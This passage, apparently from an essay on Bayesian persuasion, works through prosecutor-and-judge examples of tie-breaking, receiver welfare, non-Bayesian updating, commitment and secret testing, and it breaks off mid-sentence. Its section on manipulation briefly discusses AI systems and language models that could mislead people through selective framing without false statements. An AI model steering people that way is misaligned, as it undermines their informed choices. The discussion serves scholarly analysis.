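*Persuasion and Matching* (Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky, 2025) uses duality to study problems where the receiver's action varies continuously and the sender always wants it higher. Under standard assumptions on the receiver's payoffs, the sender never needs a report that pools more than two states. The paper cites an example from earlier work on bank stress tests, where the regulator pools the weakest banks it wants funded with the strongest banks.

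### Does it all hang on a tie?

Nearly every optimal rule in this section leaves the receiver indifferent and works only if she then does what the sender wants. But a judge who puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 could just as reasonably acquit, and the 60% conviction rate would then fall to zero.

The prosecutor loses very little by avoiding the tie, since aiming for a posterior of 0.51 still gets him convictions in 58.8% of cases. To examine whether this is always possible, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2024), in *Perfect Bayesian Persuasion*, drop the assumption about ties and ask what payoffs the sender could get in equilibrium. The highest is the usual closure at the prior. The lowest is the closure at the prior when S is redrawn with every tie broken against the sender. If the two are equal, the sender's payoff is unique, and the receiver must break ties in the sender's favour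 in equilibrium, since otherwise the sender would shift his reporting rule slightly to avoid them.

With finitely many states and actions, the sender's payoff is unique if every action is the receiver's only best choice at some belief. The sender can then break a tie by changing the report to shift the receiver's belief slightly toward one where the desired action is the only best choice. The condition on actions holds for all receiver payoffs except a set of measure zero.

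The exceptions can still be drastic. Lipnowski and colleagues give the judge two ways to convict, life imprisonment and the death penalty, and suppose that she regards them as equivalent. The prosecutor gets 1 for a life sentence, 0 for an acquittal and −1 for an execution. At a prior of 0.25, the standard rule leads to conviction half of the time and earns him 0.5 if the judge breaks ties his way. If she chooses execution instead, it earns him −0.5, and he does better to stay silent and get 0. Slightly stronger evidence wouldn't solve his problem, because no evidence about guilt will make her prefer one sentence to the other. It is easy to imagine real receivers who are indifferent about some feature of a decision that the sender cares about a great deal.

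Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) prove in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* that the sender's payoff is robust to arbitrarily small errors about the receiver's preferences in exactly those problems where it is robust to changes in tie-breaking, which again means almost all of them. They give an example of an exception, in which a job candidate, who is equally likely to be qualified or not, chooses whom the recruiter asks for references. The candidate gets 0 from a rejection, 0.1 from a short contract and 1 from a long one. The recruiter offers a short contract when the probability that the candidate is qualified reaches 0.75, and considers a long one only when certain, and even then is indifferent between the two contracts. If the recruiter breaks ties in the candidate's favor, full disclosure gives the candidate an expected payoff of 0.5. If the recruiter's payoff from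 the long contract is even slightly lower, the recruiter never offers one, and the candidate can get at most 0.1 × 0.5/0.75, or about 0.07.

That result applies to the sender's payoff, but not to any particular rule. Yang and Zhang describe an apple seller whose apples are good with probability 1/3 and who calls a bad apple "probably good" 49.9% of the time. The buyer buys whenever she hears this, but if she thinks the share of good apples is 0.32 instead, she never buys. A careful sender therefore leaves a margin, which lowers his payoff only a little. A prosecutor who aims for 0.55 still gets convictions in 54.5% of cases, even if he is wrong about the judge's threshold by five percentage points. Larger uncertainty about the threshold changes the shape of the best rule. A margin also helps when the receiver has to learn from experience what the reports mean. *Persuading a Behavioral Agent*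 (2023) studies a receiver who picks actions that have done nearly best against past reports. A sender who leaves enough margin does almost as well against her as against the fully rational judge.

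## Is the receiver harmed?

A sender can gain a lot from steering the receiver without leaving her worse off than with no report. Under the prosecutor's optimal rule, the judge reaches the correct verdict in 70 of 100 cases, the same number as with no report but 30 fewer than under full disclosure.

The judge acquits 30 guilty defendants if she gets no report, and convicts 30 innocent ones under the prosecutor's rule. She minds these mistakes equally, so she breaks even. A judge with a threshold of 0.9 minds a wrongful conviction nine times as much as a wrongful acquittal, so the prosecutor has to offer her stronger evidence. His best rule then leads her to convict all 30 guilty defendants and about 3.3 innocent ones. Nine times 3.3 is about 30, so she also breaks even.

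### Who gets the value of the information?

Since the judge is indifferent when she convicts, her expected payoff is the same as if she had ignored the report and acquitted everyone. Full disclosure would have been worth 0.3 to her, but the prosecutor's rule is worth 0, so only he gains from the information.

Alonso and Câmara (2016) show in *Persuading Voters* that the same thing happens with any number of states if one person must approve or reject a proposal and the sender only wants approval. The sender adds unfavourable cases to the favourable ones, starting with those that hurt the receiver least, until the receiver is indifferent between approving and rejecting.

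With more than two actions, the receiver may gain from the sender's report. Suppose the judge from the previous section can also convict on a lesser charge, the prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and a lesser conviction is worth half as much to the prosecutor as a full one. His best reporting rule leaves her with a posterior of 0 or 0.8. At 0.8 she is indifferent between the two convictions and much prefers either to an acquittal. Her expected payoff rises from 0.70 with no report to 0.88, out of a possible 1. If a lesser conviction is instead worth 0.7 of a full one to the prosecutor, he aims for a posterior of 0.5, and she gains nothing. The judge does better when the prosecutor values a lesser conviction less, because he then provides the stronger evidence needed for a full one.

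### Why a Bayesian can't expect to lose by listening

The statistician David Blackwell proved the general result behind this in the early 1950s. In his sense, one reporting rule is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first rule's reports can reproduce the second's. Full disclosure is more informative than the prosecutor's rule because anyone with a perfect test could imitate that rule by changing three in seven of the "innocent" results to "guilty" at random. Under his theorem, the more informative rule is at least as good for every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever her options and whatever she cares about. Conversely, a rule that is at least as good for all of them must be more informative.

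Every report is at least as informative as no report, so a Bayesian receiver can't expect to lose by listening. She could always ignore the report and take her default action. She takes a different action only if it has a higher expected payoff at her posterior, and her posterior is correct.

This result holds on average. The judge wrongly convicts 30 innocent people whom she would have acquitted if she had ignored the report, but she would then also have acquitted 30 guilty people. The theorem also compares the report with no report at all. If the prosecutor's investigation replaces one by an independent laboratory that would have found the truth, the judge reaches 30 fewer correct verdicts.

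The argument holds only if the receiver alone controls the decision, knows the reporting rule, starts from the right prior and applies Bayes's rule correctly. It does not rule out harm to anyone else.

### The defendants

Without a report, an innocent defendant always goes free. Under the prosecutor's rule, the judge convicts an innocent defendant with probability 3/7. A guilty defendant's chance of conviction rises from 0 to 1, as it would under full disclosure. So innocent defendants are the only defendants who are worse off under this rule than under full disclosure.

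In *Persuasion and Welfare*, Doval and Smolin (2021) study how information policies affect the people a decision is about, calculating expected welfare separately for each type. They point out that under any reporting rule, beliefs about a person move toward the truth on average. In the courtroom example, the judge's average posterior probability of guilt for an innocent defendant is 3/7 × 0.5, or about 0.21, below the prior of 0.3. The report therefore improves her average opinion of innocent defendants, yet it sends 43% of them to prison. They gain nothing when her belief falls from 0.3 to 0, because she would have acquitted them anyway, but they are convicted when it rises to 0.5.

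Third parties can also gain from steering. Doval and Smolin describe an online marketplace that can tell a seller something about a shopper's type. Shoppers value the product at 1, 2 or 3. The probabilities of these values are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5 for the 40% of shoppers who are keen, and 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 for the other 60%. A seller with no further information charges 2. Keen shoppers then gain 0.6 on average from trade, and the others gain 0.2.

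Suppose that, under the marketplace's rule, the seller's probability that the shopper is the less keen type is 0.75 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in the rest. At 0.75 the seller is just willing to cut the price to 1, and at 0.5 just willing to keep it at 2. The average gain rises to 0.8 for keen shoppers and 0.4 for the others. The seller's expected revenue is 1.12 with or without the report. Like the judge, the seller is steered but no worse off, but here the steering benefits both types of shopper.

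Doval and Smolin give an exact condition for when some rule is better than silence for every type. No rule is better than silence for the defendants, because silence already acquits them all. If the prior were above the judge's threshold, she would convict everyone by default, and any report that changed a verdict would benefit that defendant.

### Voters

Steering can harm receivers when there are several of them. In an example from Alonso and Câmara, three voters decide by simple majority whether to adopt a politician's proposal. There are three equally likely states. In each state, the proposal gives a different voter a payoff of 1.1 and the other two −1 each. Rejecting it gives everyone 0.

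With no information, the proposal is worth −0.3 to each voter, and all three reject it. Under full disclosure, the two losers vote it down. The politician therefore commissions a study that identifies one of the two losers, chosen at random. Each of the remaining voters now has an even chance of being the winner, so the proposal is worth 0.05 to each of them, and they outvote the third. The proposal therefore always passes, and each voter's expected payoff is 0.3 lower than it would be with no study.

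All three voters know the rule, share the politician's prior and update correctly. Blackwell's argument doesn't apply to them because a voter who ignores the study cannot stop the other two from acting on it.

Alonso and Câmara prove that under simple majority rule, a politician's optimal study never makes a majority of voters better off than no study, and it makes a majority strictly worse off whenever the politician has to win over different coalitions with different study results. This can happen even if the voters would all agree once they knew all the facts, because a partial report can make them disagree.

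Requiring unanimity removes the danger, since each voter can then block the proposal. In the example, the three payoffs always add to −0.9, so no study could convince all three voters, and the proposal fails. Unanimity can also block worthwhile proposals. But Alonso and Câmara find that if the voters rank the states in the same order and would agree under full disclosure, every voter does at least as well under unanimity as under any weaker rule, because unanimity forces the politician to supply better information.

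### A judge who is wrong about the rule

Suppose the judge believes that innocent defendants yield g with probability 3/7, but the true figure is 5/7. Of the 70 innocent people, 50 now yield g instead of 30. The judge still thinks that half of the defendants who yield g are guilty, so she convicts all 80, though only 30 are guilty. Her verdicts are right for those 30 and for the 20 innocent people she acquits, or 50% of the time, compared with 70% if she had received no report.

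If the judge convicts on g and innocent defendants yield g with probability q, she is right about 100 − 70q of the 100 defendants. At q = 3/7 this is exactly 70, the number she would get right with no report, so even a slight error in the prosecutor's favour makes the report worse than having none. By contrast, if she believes an ordinary test implicates one innocent person in ten when it really implicates three in ten, she still gets 79 verdicts right. A rule that is optimal for the sender removes this margin for error. A receiver facing such a rule therefore has far more reason to check it than one facing an ordinary test of unknown quality, even if both were honestly described.

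The receiver can also know the rule but misread the result. If she mistakes one i in ten for a g without realising it, she convicts four more innocent people and is right 66% of the time. *Misinterpreted Persuasion* (Sun, 2024) analyses a receiver who sometimes mistakes one report for another. If she allows for her errors, she loses nothing, because the sender has to compensate for them. But if she is unaware of them, she demands too little information and makes worse decisions, and the sender benefits.

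### When sender and receiver have different priors

A receiver with the wrong prior can lose in much the same way. If the judge thinks 30% of defendants are guilty but only 20% are, the prosecutor's original rule still persuades her. Out of every 100 defendants, she convicts the 20 guilty people and about 34 innocent ones. She is right 66% of the time, but would be right 80% of the time if she acquitted everyone.

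But often nobody knows whose prior is right. The companion paper *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a sender and a receiver who openly disagree about the odds but agree on how the experiment works. In its main example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a new project. The project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects. The politician assigns these values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat assigns them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50.

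The bureaucrat expects a benefit of 1.7 and the politician expects 1.1, so she doesn't want him to learn the truth. If they shared a prior, she could not gain from any experiment, because effort is linear in beliefs. Since their priors differ, she can gain from a trial that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it is not, the bureaucrat's estimate rises to 1.83. He thinks this has a 60% chance of happening and she thinks it has a 90% chance, so she expects the trial to raise average effort from 1.7 to 1.8.

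Whether the trial harms the bureaucrat depends on whose probabilities are used. His payoff in the example is the benefit times his effort, minus half the square of his effort. The trial raises his expected payoff from 1.445 to 1.458 under his own prior, but lowers it from 0.425 to 0.342 under the politician's. He therefore welcomes the trial, even though she expects it to lead him to waste more effort.

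Alonso and Câmara show that such opportunities are typical. If there are at least three states, the receiver's action equals the value he expects, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action, then for almost every pair of priors some experiment benefits the sender. This holds even for a sender who only wants to minimize the receiver's payoff. Under a shared prior, such a sender would stay silent. With different priors, he can offer information that he expects to harm the receiver, because the receiver expects to benefit from it.

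The receiver has little reason to refuse the sender's experiment. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when two people have different priors, each expects, roughly speaking, that a more informative experiment will on average bring the other's belief closer to his own prior. Blackwell's theorem still guarantees that the receiver won't expect to lose, but only as judged by his own prior, which the sender disputes.

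### Errors in updating

People often depart from Bayes's rule. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that this can make them either easier or harder to exploit. They study receivers whose posterior is a fixed distortion of the correct one. The sender can still solve his problem by plotting his payoff against the correct posterior, given that the receiver acts on the distorted one, and taking the concave closure.

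Suppose the judge moves too far from her prior of 0.3, or not far enough, and the prosecutor knows this and designs his best rule accordingly:

| Distance the judge moves, relative to Bayes's rule | Correct posterior after g | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as far (stopping at certainty) | 0.4 | 75 | 55 |
| Exactly as far | 0.5 | 60 | 70 |
| Half as far | 0.7 | 42.9 | 87.1 |
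| Two sevenths as far | 1 | 30 | 100 |
| Less than two sevenths as far | none persuades her | 0 | 70 |

A judge who overreacts to the evidence does worse than she would with no report. One who underreacts can do better than a perfect Bayesian, because the prosecutor has to bring her stronger evidence. If she moves only two sevenths of the way from her prior to the Bayesian posterior, only proof of guilt will persuade her, so he provides it. If she moves less than that, he can't persuade her at all, and she acquits everyone, as she would with no report.

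De Clippel and Zhang find a similar pattern for a shopper who is prejudiced against a product. The firm has to limit its recommendation to cases where the product suits her better, and up to a point this makes her better off than a rational shopper. A prejudice in favour of the product leaves her worse off than if she had never heard from the firm. A receiver can also benefit from overlooking the connection between two facts, and *Persuasion with simplistic worldviews* (Senkov and Kerman, 2025) gives an exact condition for this.

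But stubbornness helps the judge only when the prosecutor responds to it. Suppose the investigation would produce a posterior of 0.6 however the judge updates. A Bayesian judge would convict 50 people and be right about 80. A judge whose belief moves half as far would reach only 0.45, acquit everyone and be right about 70.

Even then she is no worse off than with silence, and this is true of underreaction in general. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, shows how overreaction differs, using a choice between doing nothing, which pays 0, and a gamble that pays 20 or loses 30. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of winning is at least 0.6, and the prior is 0.5. A report that correctly raises the chance to 9/16 should therefore not change the receiver's choice to do nothing. A receiver who overreacts and puts the chance at 5/8 takes the gamble, and her expected loss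 at the true odds is about 1.9. A receiver who underreacts may pass up a good gamble, but she then gets 0, the same as without the report.

More information can still leave an underreacting receiver worse off. In another of Whitmeyer's examples, the receiver moves only halfway from her prior to the correct posterior. One report leaves the correct posterior at 0 or 3/4. A more detailed one splits the 3/4 into 5/8 and 7/8. When the correct posterior is 5/8, she wrongly declines the gamble, and her expected payoff falls from 5 under the first report to about 4.6 under the second. Whitmeyer proves that among rules that distort the correct posterior in a fixed way, only Bayes's rule guarantees that more information never hurts and sometimes helps.

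*The Perils of Overreaction* (2024) finds that a malevolent principal who designs the choices on offer, including their stakes, can make an overreacting agent's expected loss as large as he likes, but cannot exploit an underreacting agent.

A receiver who fails to notice that several reports repeat the same evidence is even worse off. De Clippel and Zhang cite work by Levy, de Barreda and Razin showing that a sender facing such a receiver can get close to his best possible outcome. Suppose the prosecutor has a nearly uninformative test that implicates every guilty defendant and 90% of innocent ones. The correct posterior after g is only 0.32. If he submits the result in nine separate documents and the judge treats them as nine independent tests, her posterior passes 0.5. She then convicts 93 of every 100 defendants and decides only 37 of the 100 cases correctly.

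A Bayesian ends up with the same belief whether evidence arrives all at once or in pieces, but for many other receivers, timing also matters. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2026) returns to the prosecutor example with a judge who neglects base rates. She gives her prior too little weight each time she updates, so her belief moves toward even odds before each update. The prosecutor can therefore start with a report that contains no information, which moves her belief toward even odds, and then present his evidence.

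In one version of this bias, the judge replaces her prior odds, initially 3 to 7, with their square root each time she updates. With a single report, the prosecutor can get about 76 convictions, and she is right 54% of the time. If he sends an empty report first, he can get about 87, and she is right 43% of the time. Kobayashi shows that, under some regularity conditions, timing never matters to the sender if and only if the receiver's updating rule is divisible, meaning that she reaches the same posterior whether she processes several pieces of evidence together or one after another.

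Stubbornness also protects a receiver less when the sender reports in steps. According to *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025), repeating information can move a conservative receiver to an action that no single report could. Suppose a judge puts the probability of guilt at 0.3, and proof of guilt moves her only a fifth of the way to certainty. Hearing the proof once raises her belief to 0.44, and she still acquits. If she hears it again and treats it as new, her belief rises to 0.55 and she convicts.

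### Is it manipulation?

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe a receiver who knows that the sender chose the information "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". They don't argue for the word "manipulating", and whether it fits depends on what makes influence manipulative.

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, uses a common distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion is open and works through reason and evidence, while manipulation is covert and exploits vulnerabilities in how someone makes decisions. A person who has been rationally persuaded understands why her belief changed and stands by it, but someone who discovers that she has been manipulated feels tricked.

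By this standard, the prosecutor does not manipulate the Bayesian judge. She knows his rule and his motive, and she could explain why she convicts. He takes advantage of her threshold, but any sensible judge choosing between two verdicts has one, so it is not a defect in her reasoning. The prosecutor who sends nine copies of the same result does manipulate her, at least if he hides what he is doing, and so does the one who uses an empty report to make her forget the base rate. A language model that also chooses the wording of its reports would have other ways to manipulate a receiver, which the theory leaves out.

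The selective use of facts is a difficulty for this view. Jones and Bergen give it as an example when they concede that there may be "no bright line" between the two kinds of persuasion. The prosecutor makes his selection before the evidence exists, by choosing what to investigate. He does this openly, but the judge still doesn't learn exactly what he wanted to keep from her.

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney (2024) proposes judging AI systems' statements by their effects. Under this standard, a statement is manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse with all the relevant information and enough time to think. This requires neither a false statement nor proof of the speaker's intent. Tarsney wants a stricter standard for AI than the one people apply to each other, partly because AI systems may be able to mislead people very effectively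 without saying anything that would normally count as dishonest.

Half of the convictions fail this standard if each report is judged separately. The judge would have acquitted the 30 innocent people in the g pile if she had heard nothing, and she would acquit them if she knew everything, but the report led her to convict them. It also led her to convict the 30 guilty people in the same pile, which was the right choice. When the rule is judged as a whole, these two effects cancel out, and the judge makes as many errors as she would if the prosecutor had investigated nothing. It would therefore be odd to call the rule manipulative because of her error rate alone. But the rule does change 60 verdicts compared with silence, all in the direction the prosecutor wanted.

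The answer also depends a lot on what counts as relevant information. Tarsney wants conditions in which people could actually be placed, so that their choices can be observed. This suggests counting only facts that someone has or could obtain. If the prosecutor's test is the best available, the judge has all the relevant information when she sees the report, and she would endorse her verdict. If he chose not to use a better test, she lacks some of that information and might not endorse the verdict. The clearest example of missing information is the school from earlier that passes three in seven of its weak students, since an employer who could see its records would turn those students down.

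## What if the sender can break or get round its commitment?

The prosecutor and the school announce a reporting rule and then keep to it. A real sender might quietly order a second test, leave out a result or alter one. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) splits commitment into three parts: the receiver knows what the sender investigated, the sender discloses all the results, and nobody can falsify them. Law or circumstance may bind a sender in one of these ways but not the others, and how much the sender can still steer the receiver depends on which part is missing.

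### One prosecutor, three kinds of constraint

Under cheap talk, the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty and can say anything. If any statement persuaded the judge to convict, he would make it about all 100 defendants, and it would carry no information. So the judge convicts nobody and is right 70% of the time. *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* (Little, 2023) proves for a two-state model that the same happens to any sender whose messages are free and who wants the receiver to do the same thing whatever the truth.

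Talk can still work between people who want similar things. In another of Little's models, the sender cares about both getting his way and the receiver's payoff, and she can believe him if he gives her payoff at least as much weight as getting his way. The prosecutor who added ρ times the judge's payoff to his own meets this condition when ρ is at least 1. When ρ is above 1, he would choose full disclosure even if he could commit to something else, so the power to commit gains him nothing.

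Now suppose the prosecutor knows the truth and holds evidence that proves it. He can withhold the evidence, but he can't forge any. If the defendant is guilty, he shows the proof. The judge knows this, so she takes silence as a sign of innocence. She convicts the 30 guilty defendants, acquits the rest, and is always right.

The same reasoning works when the truth comes in degrees. In an example from Little, the state is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the receiver's action equals her estimate of it. The sender wants the action to be as high as possible and can either prove the number or say nothing. If the receiver expected silence from every sender with a number below 1/2, she would respond to silence with an estimate of 1/4. Any sender with a number above 1/4, such as 0.4, would then do better to prove it. Silence would now imply a number below 1/4, so the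 receiver's estimate would fall to 1/8, and senders with numbers above 1/8 would do better to prove them too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues down to 0.

Unravelling can stop early if the receiver has only a few actions, because a sender who already gets what he wants has no reason to prove more. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) shows that the sender can sometimes do as well this way as under commitment. In the courtroom with only two states, verifiable evidence can't get the prosecutor more than 30 convictions. But suppose the court also has a record of the weekday on which each defendant was born, which has nothing to do with guilt. The prosecutor might then be able to prove that a defendant "is guilty or was born on a Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday", without proving which. This is true of all 30 guilty defendants and of three sevenths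 of the innocent ones, another 30 people. If he makes the statement whenever it is true, and the judge treats any other statement consistent with innocence as a sign of innocence, she convicts 60 people, just as under commitment.

The weekday replaces the randomness in the prosecutor's original rule. Titova and Zhang prove that with two actions and a sufficiently rich set of states, a sender with verifiable evidence can always get the commitment payoff in some equilibrium, where each side does its best given what the other does. The game also has an equilibrium in which the prosecutor reveals everything, so a judge who is suspicious of the odd statement about weekdays can hold him to 30.

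With only two states, the outcomes are:

| What the prosecutor can do | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Say anything (cheap talk) | 0 | 70 |
| Withhold proof but not forge it | 30 | 100 |
| Commit in advance to any reporting rule | 60 | 70 |

Commitment can therefore raise or lower what the receiver learns, depending on what the sender could have done without it. With commitment, the judge learns more than she would from cheap talk but reaches no more correct verdicts, and she reaches 30 fewer than she would with verifiable evidence. A prosecutor who has to prove his claims can't stay vague about a defendant without the judge inferring innocence. A rule fixed in advance removes that pressure, because it gives him a legitimate reason to report g about some innocent people.

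### Why no other method beats commitment

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove in an appendix that no form of communication can give a sender more than the commitment payoff. Suppose the prosecutor uses some other method, such as partial proof, expensive gestures or a long exchange of letters. In equilibrium the judge understands his strategy. Whatever she sees, including silence, leaves her with some posterior, and these posteriors average to the prior. A committed prosecutor could choose a reporting rule that produces the same posteriors with the same probabilities in each state. The judge would then take the same actions, and he wouldn't need to make any expensive gestures. Since he can copy any other method this way, his best rule does at least as well as any of them.

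So no prosecutor can get more than 60 convictions from a judge who understands what the prosecutor is doing, though he can get more from a judge who is wrong about his rule, like the one in the previous section. The limit also applies only to influence through information, so a sender who can pay or threaten the receiver may exceed it.

### When the sender can sometimes replace the report

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a case between full commitment and cheap talk. The sender announces a reporting rule, but the rule holds only with some probability, called his credibility. Otherwise, he learns the state and sends whatever report he likes. The receiver knows this probability but can't tell whether a given report came from the rule.

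Suppose the prosecutor's credibility is 0.8. When he can interfere, he always reports g, so 14 of the 70 innocent defendants are reported as g through tampering. The judge will convict on g as long as no more than 30 of the defendants reported as g are innocent, which leaves room for 16 of the other 56. The prosecutor therefore announces a stricter rule, under which an innocent defendant is reported as g with probability 2/7 instead of 3/7. The g reports again cover 30 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, and the judge convicts all 60.

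He can compensate in this way until his credibility falls to 4/7, or about 57%, when tampering alone puts 30 innocent people in the pile. Below that level, even a perfect test can't make g persuasive enough, and convictions drop from 60 to 0. The judge is right 70% of the time at every level of credibility, so she gains nothing when he is less trustworthy, but she loses if she doesn't know that he is. If he kept his original rule and tampered with one report in five while she trusted him completely, she would convict 68 people and be right 62% of the time.

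In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, by contrast, the receiver can gain from lower credibility. A country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible and commissions a report on the economy from the central bank. The economy is good or bad with equal probability. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns 3/4 in a good economy and loses 1/4 in a bad one. The firm therefore makes a small investment if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 1/4 but below 3/4, and a large investment if it thinks the probability is at least 3/4. The leader's payoff is 2 for a large investment, 1 for a small one and 0 for none.

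If the bank is fully credible, the leader's best report leaves the firm's posterior at 3/4 half of the time and at 1/4 otherwise. The firm invests 1.5 on average, and its expected profit is 0.25, the same as with no report. If credibility falls to 2/3, the leader does best to commission a report that reveals the state exactly. The firm then sees a favourable report two thirds of the time, including every time the leader interferes, and this interference lowers the firm's posterior after a favourable report from 1 to exactly 3/4.

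| Credibility of the bank | Leader's average payoff | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1 | 0.25 |

The firm gains because the fully credible leader's unfavourable report withheld some information. After that report, the firm still believes the economy is good with probability 1/4, and is only just willing to make a small investment. When tampering makes the favourable report less convincing, the leader has to make the official report more accurate to compensate, which also makes the unfavourable report more informative. The same can't happen with the prosecutor's report i, since it already proves innocence.

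Lipnowski and colleagues generalise this contrast. The prosecutor's reports either reveal the state or produce the outcome he likes best. If a sender's best rules do not always take this form, then except in some special cases there is a prior at which the receiver does strictly better when the sender is less credible. In the example, the firm benefits only when credibility is between 2/3 and 3/4, and below 2/3 it learns nothing.

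Sudden collapses like these are common at intermediate levels of credibility but rare near full credibility. A sender who almost always keeps to the rule can expect nearly the whole commitment payoff, provided the receiver will take the sender's favourite action without having ruled out any state. The job candidate from earlier doesn't meet this condition. If there is even a slight chance of tampering, no reference can make the recruiter certain enough to offer a long contract, so the candidate loses most of the payoff.

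### When the receiver sees only the totals

A receiver may be unable to check how a sender produces individual reports but still see how often each report occurs, as when universities publish their grade distributions. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) studies a sender who can tamper with reports freely as long as the frequency of each report stays the same.

In their example, 30 of a dealer's 100 used cars are good, and buyers want a car only if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The dealer gets 2 for any car she sells. An unsold good car is worth 1 to her, and an unsold bad one is worth nothing. If she can commit, she passes all 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones, sells 60 and makes 120. But if buyers can see only that 60 cars have passed, she can fail the good cars and pass 60 bad ones. She still sells 60 cars and also keeps the 30 good ones, for a total of 150. Buyers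 who foresee this won't buy at all.

Lin and Liu show that no other rule would help the dealer. Under any rule that sold some cars and not others, she could keep a good car that was meant to be sold and sell a bad one in its place. When competition sets the price, a dealer who could fully commit would reveal the quality of every car, but one who can commit only to the totals can't credibly reveal anything useful.

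This problem doesn't arise for a school with the same proportions of strong and weak students if its payoff is 2 for placing a strong student and 1 for placing a weak one. Failing a strong student to pass a weak one would lower its payoff by 1, so employers can trust it to follow its usual rule.

The prosecutor falls exactly between the dealer and the school, because he values every conviction equally, whoever the defendant is, and so gains nothing from a swap. Lin and Liu conclude that a sender of this kind loses nothing if he can commit only to the totals. But trust in him is fragile, because a swap wouldn't make him worse off either. A slight preference for convicting guilty people would give him a reason to keep to the rule. If he slightly preferred to convict innocent people, perhaps because they put up less of a fight, he would be in the dealer's position and the judge should ignore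 him. Totals are also of little use for a decision that comes up only once.

### Secret tests

Hiding a result gains the sender nothing if the receiver knows the test took place. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider a sender who chooses a test publicly, sees the result privately, and may then withhold it but not falsify it. This game has the same equilibrium outcomes as their original model. If the prosecutor keeps quiet after a test the judge knows about, the judge infers that the result was i.

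The case is different if the receiver doesn't know how many tests there were. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, have in mind drug companies, which register some trials in advance and can run others after approval. In their model, the sender first runs a test whose result both sides see. He can then run more tests in private and disclose whichever results he likes. Only he knows how many he can run.

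In one example, the receiver chooses action 0, 2 or 3, and the sender's payoff equals the action. The state is good or bad, and the receiver switches from 0 to 2 when the probability of the good state reaches 1/3, and from 2 to 3 when it reaches 2/3. Suppose 20 cases out of 100 are good. The sender's best public test groups all 20 good cases with 40 bad ones, so the receiver assigns the good state a probability of exactly 1/3 in that group. She chooses action 2 in those 60 cases and 0 in the others, which gives the sender an average payoff of 1.2.

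Suppose that half of all senders can also run one secret test. In each of the 60 cases, such a sender would test for the truth and show the result only if it proved the state good, which would raise the action from 2 to 3. This removes 10 good cases. Only 10 of the remaining 50 are good, so a receiver who sees no further evidence should put the probability of a good state at 1/5 and choose action 0. The original plan then fails even for senders who have no secret test. Using a formula derived by Dai and colleagues, the sender can now expect at most 1.05 in any equilibrium, compared with 1.2 under commitment and 0.6 under full disclosure.

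As the second section explained, a sender who has chosen an optimal rule never wants more information to come out afterwards. That applies to tests where the receiver sees every result, good or bad. A further public test would gain the sender nothing here, because bad results would lower the receiver's action. A secret test is tempting because the sender can hide any bad results.

Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender couldn't gain by proving any state it leaves possible. The belief of 1/3 is not credible, because proof of the good state would raise the action. Both of the prosecutor's posteriors are credible. At 0 the judge is certain of innocence, and no genuine evidence can change her mind. At 1/2 she already convicts, so the prosecutor would gain nothing by proving guilt. Under standard assumptions about preferences, they show that if the best public test produces only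 credible beliefs, the sender can get the commitment payoff in some equilibrium, however uncertain the receiver is about the sender's secret tests. If the test produces even one belief that isn't credible, then for some forms of that uncertainty the sender gets less than the commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

With only two verdicts, the prosecutor isn't tempted to look for more evidence in secret, but a third verdict can change that. In the earlier example with a lesser charge worth 0.7 of a full conviction, he starts from a prior of 0.3 and aims for a posterior of 0.5, which is enough only for the lesser charge. Proof of guilt would get him a full conviction, so he would be tempted to look for it secretly, and the judge would have to wonder whether he had looked and failed. If the lesser charge is worth only 0.5 to him, he aims for a full conviction at a posterior of 0.8, and the temptation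 disappears.

Secret tests hurt the sender only when the receiver is unsure how many he can run. If she knew that he could run exactly three more, he could run three that were certain to be uninformative and show her all the results, so she would know he was hiding nothing. Dai and colleagues show that the sender gets the full commitment payoff whenever the receiver knows the number, and nearly all of it in some equilibrium when she is nearly sure.

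### Even the first test can be secret

In Arieli and Stewart's model, the receiver sees no public test. The sender runs one or more tests in private, so nobody else knows how many he ran, which ones, or what the results were. He can then show whichever results he likes, but he can't falsify them. Even so, he can often get the full commitment payoff.

They illustrate this with a company whose product is equally likely to be good or bad. A buyer adopts it if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. A committed company would choose a test that good products always pass and bad ones pass one time in three, so buyers would adopt two thirds of all products. Now suppose the company can test in secret, and can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. If it ran the same test as often as it could and showed a pass whenever it had one,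 half of all bad products would produce at least one pass. A product with a pass would then be good with probability only 2/3, which is too low for buyers to adopt it.

The company therefore uses a stricter test, which bad products pass one time in five. A bad product gets at least one pass with probability 0.2 if the company can run the test once, 0.36 if it can run it twice and 0.488 if it can run it three times. Over all the possible numbers of tests, the average is

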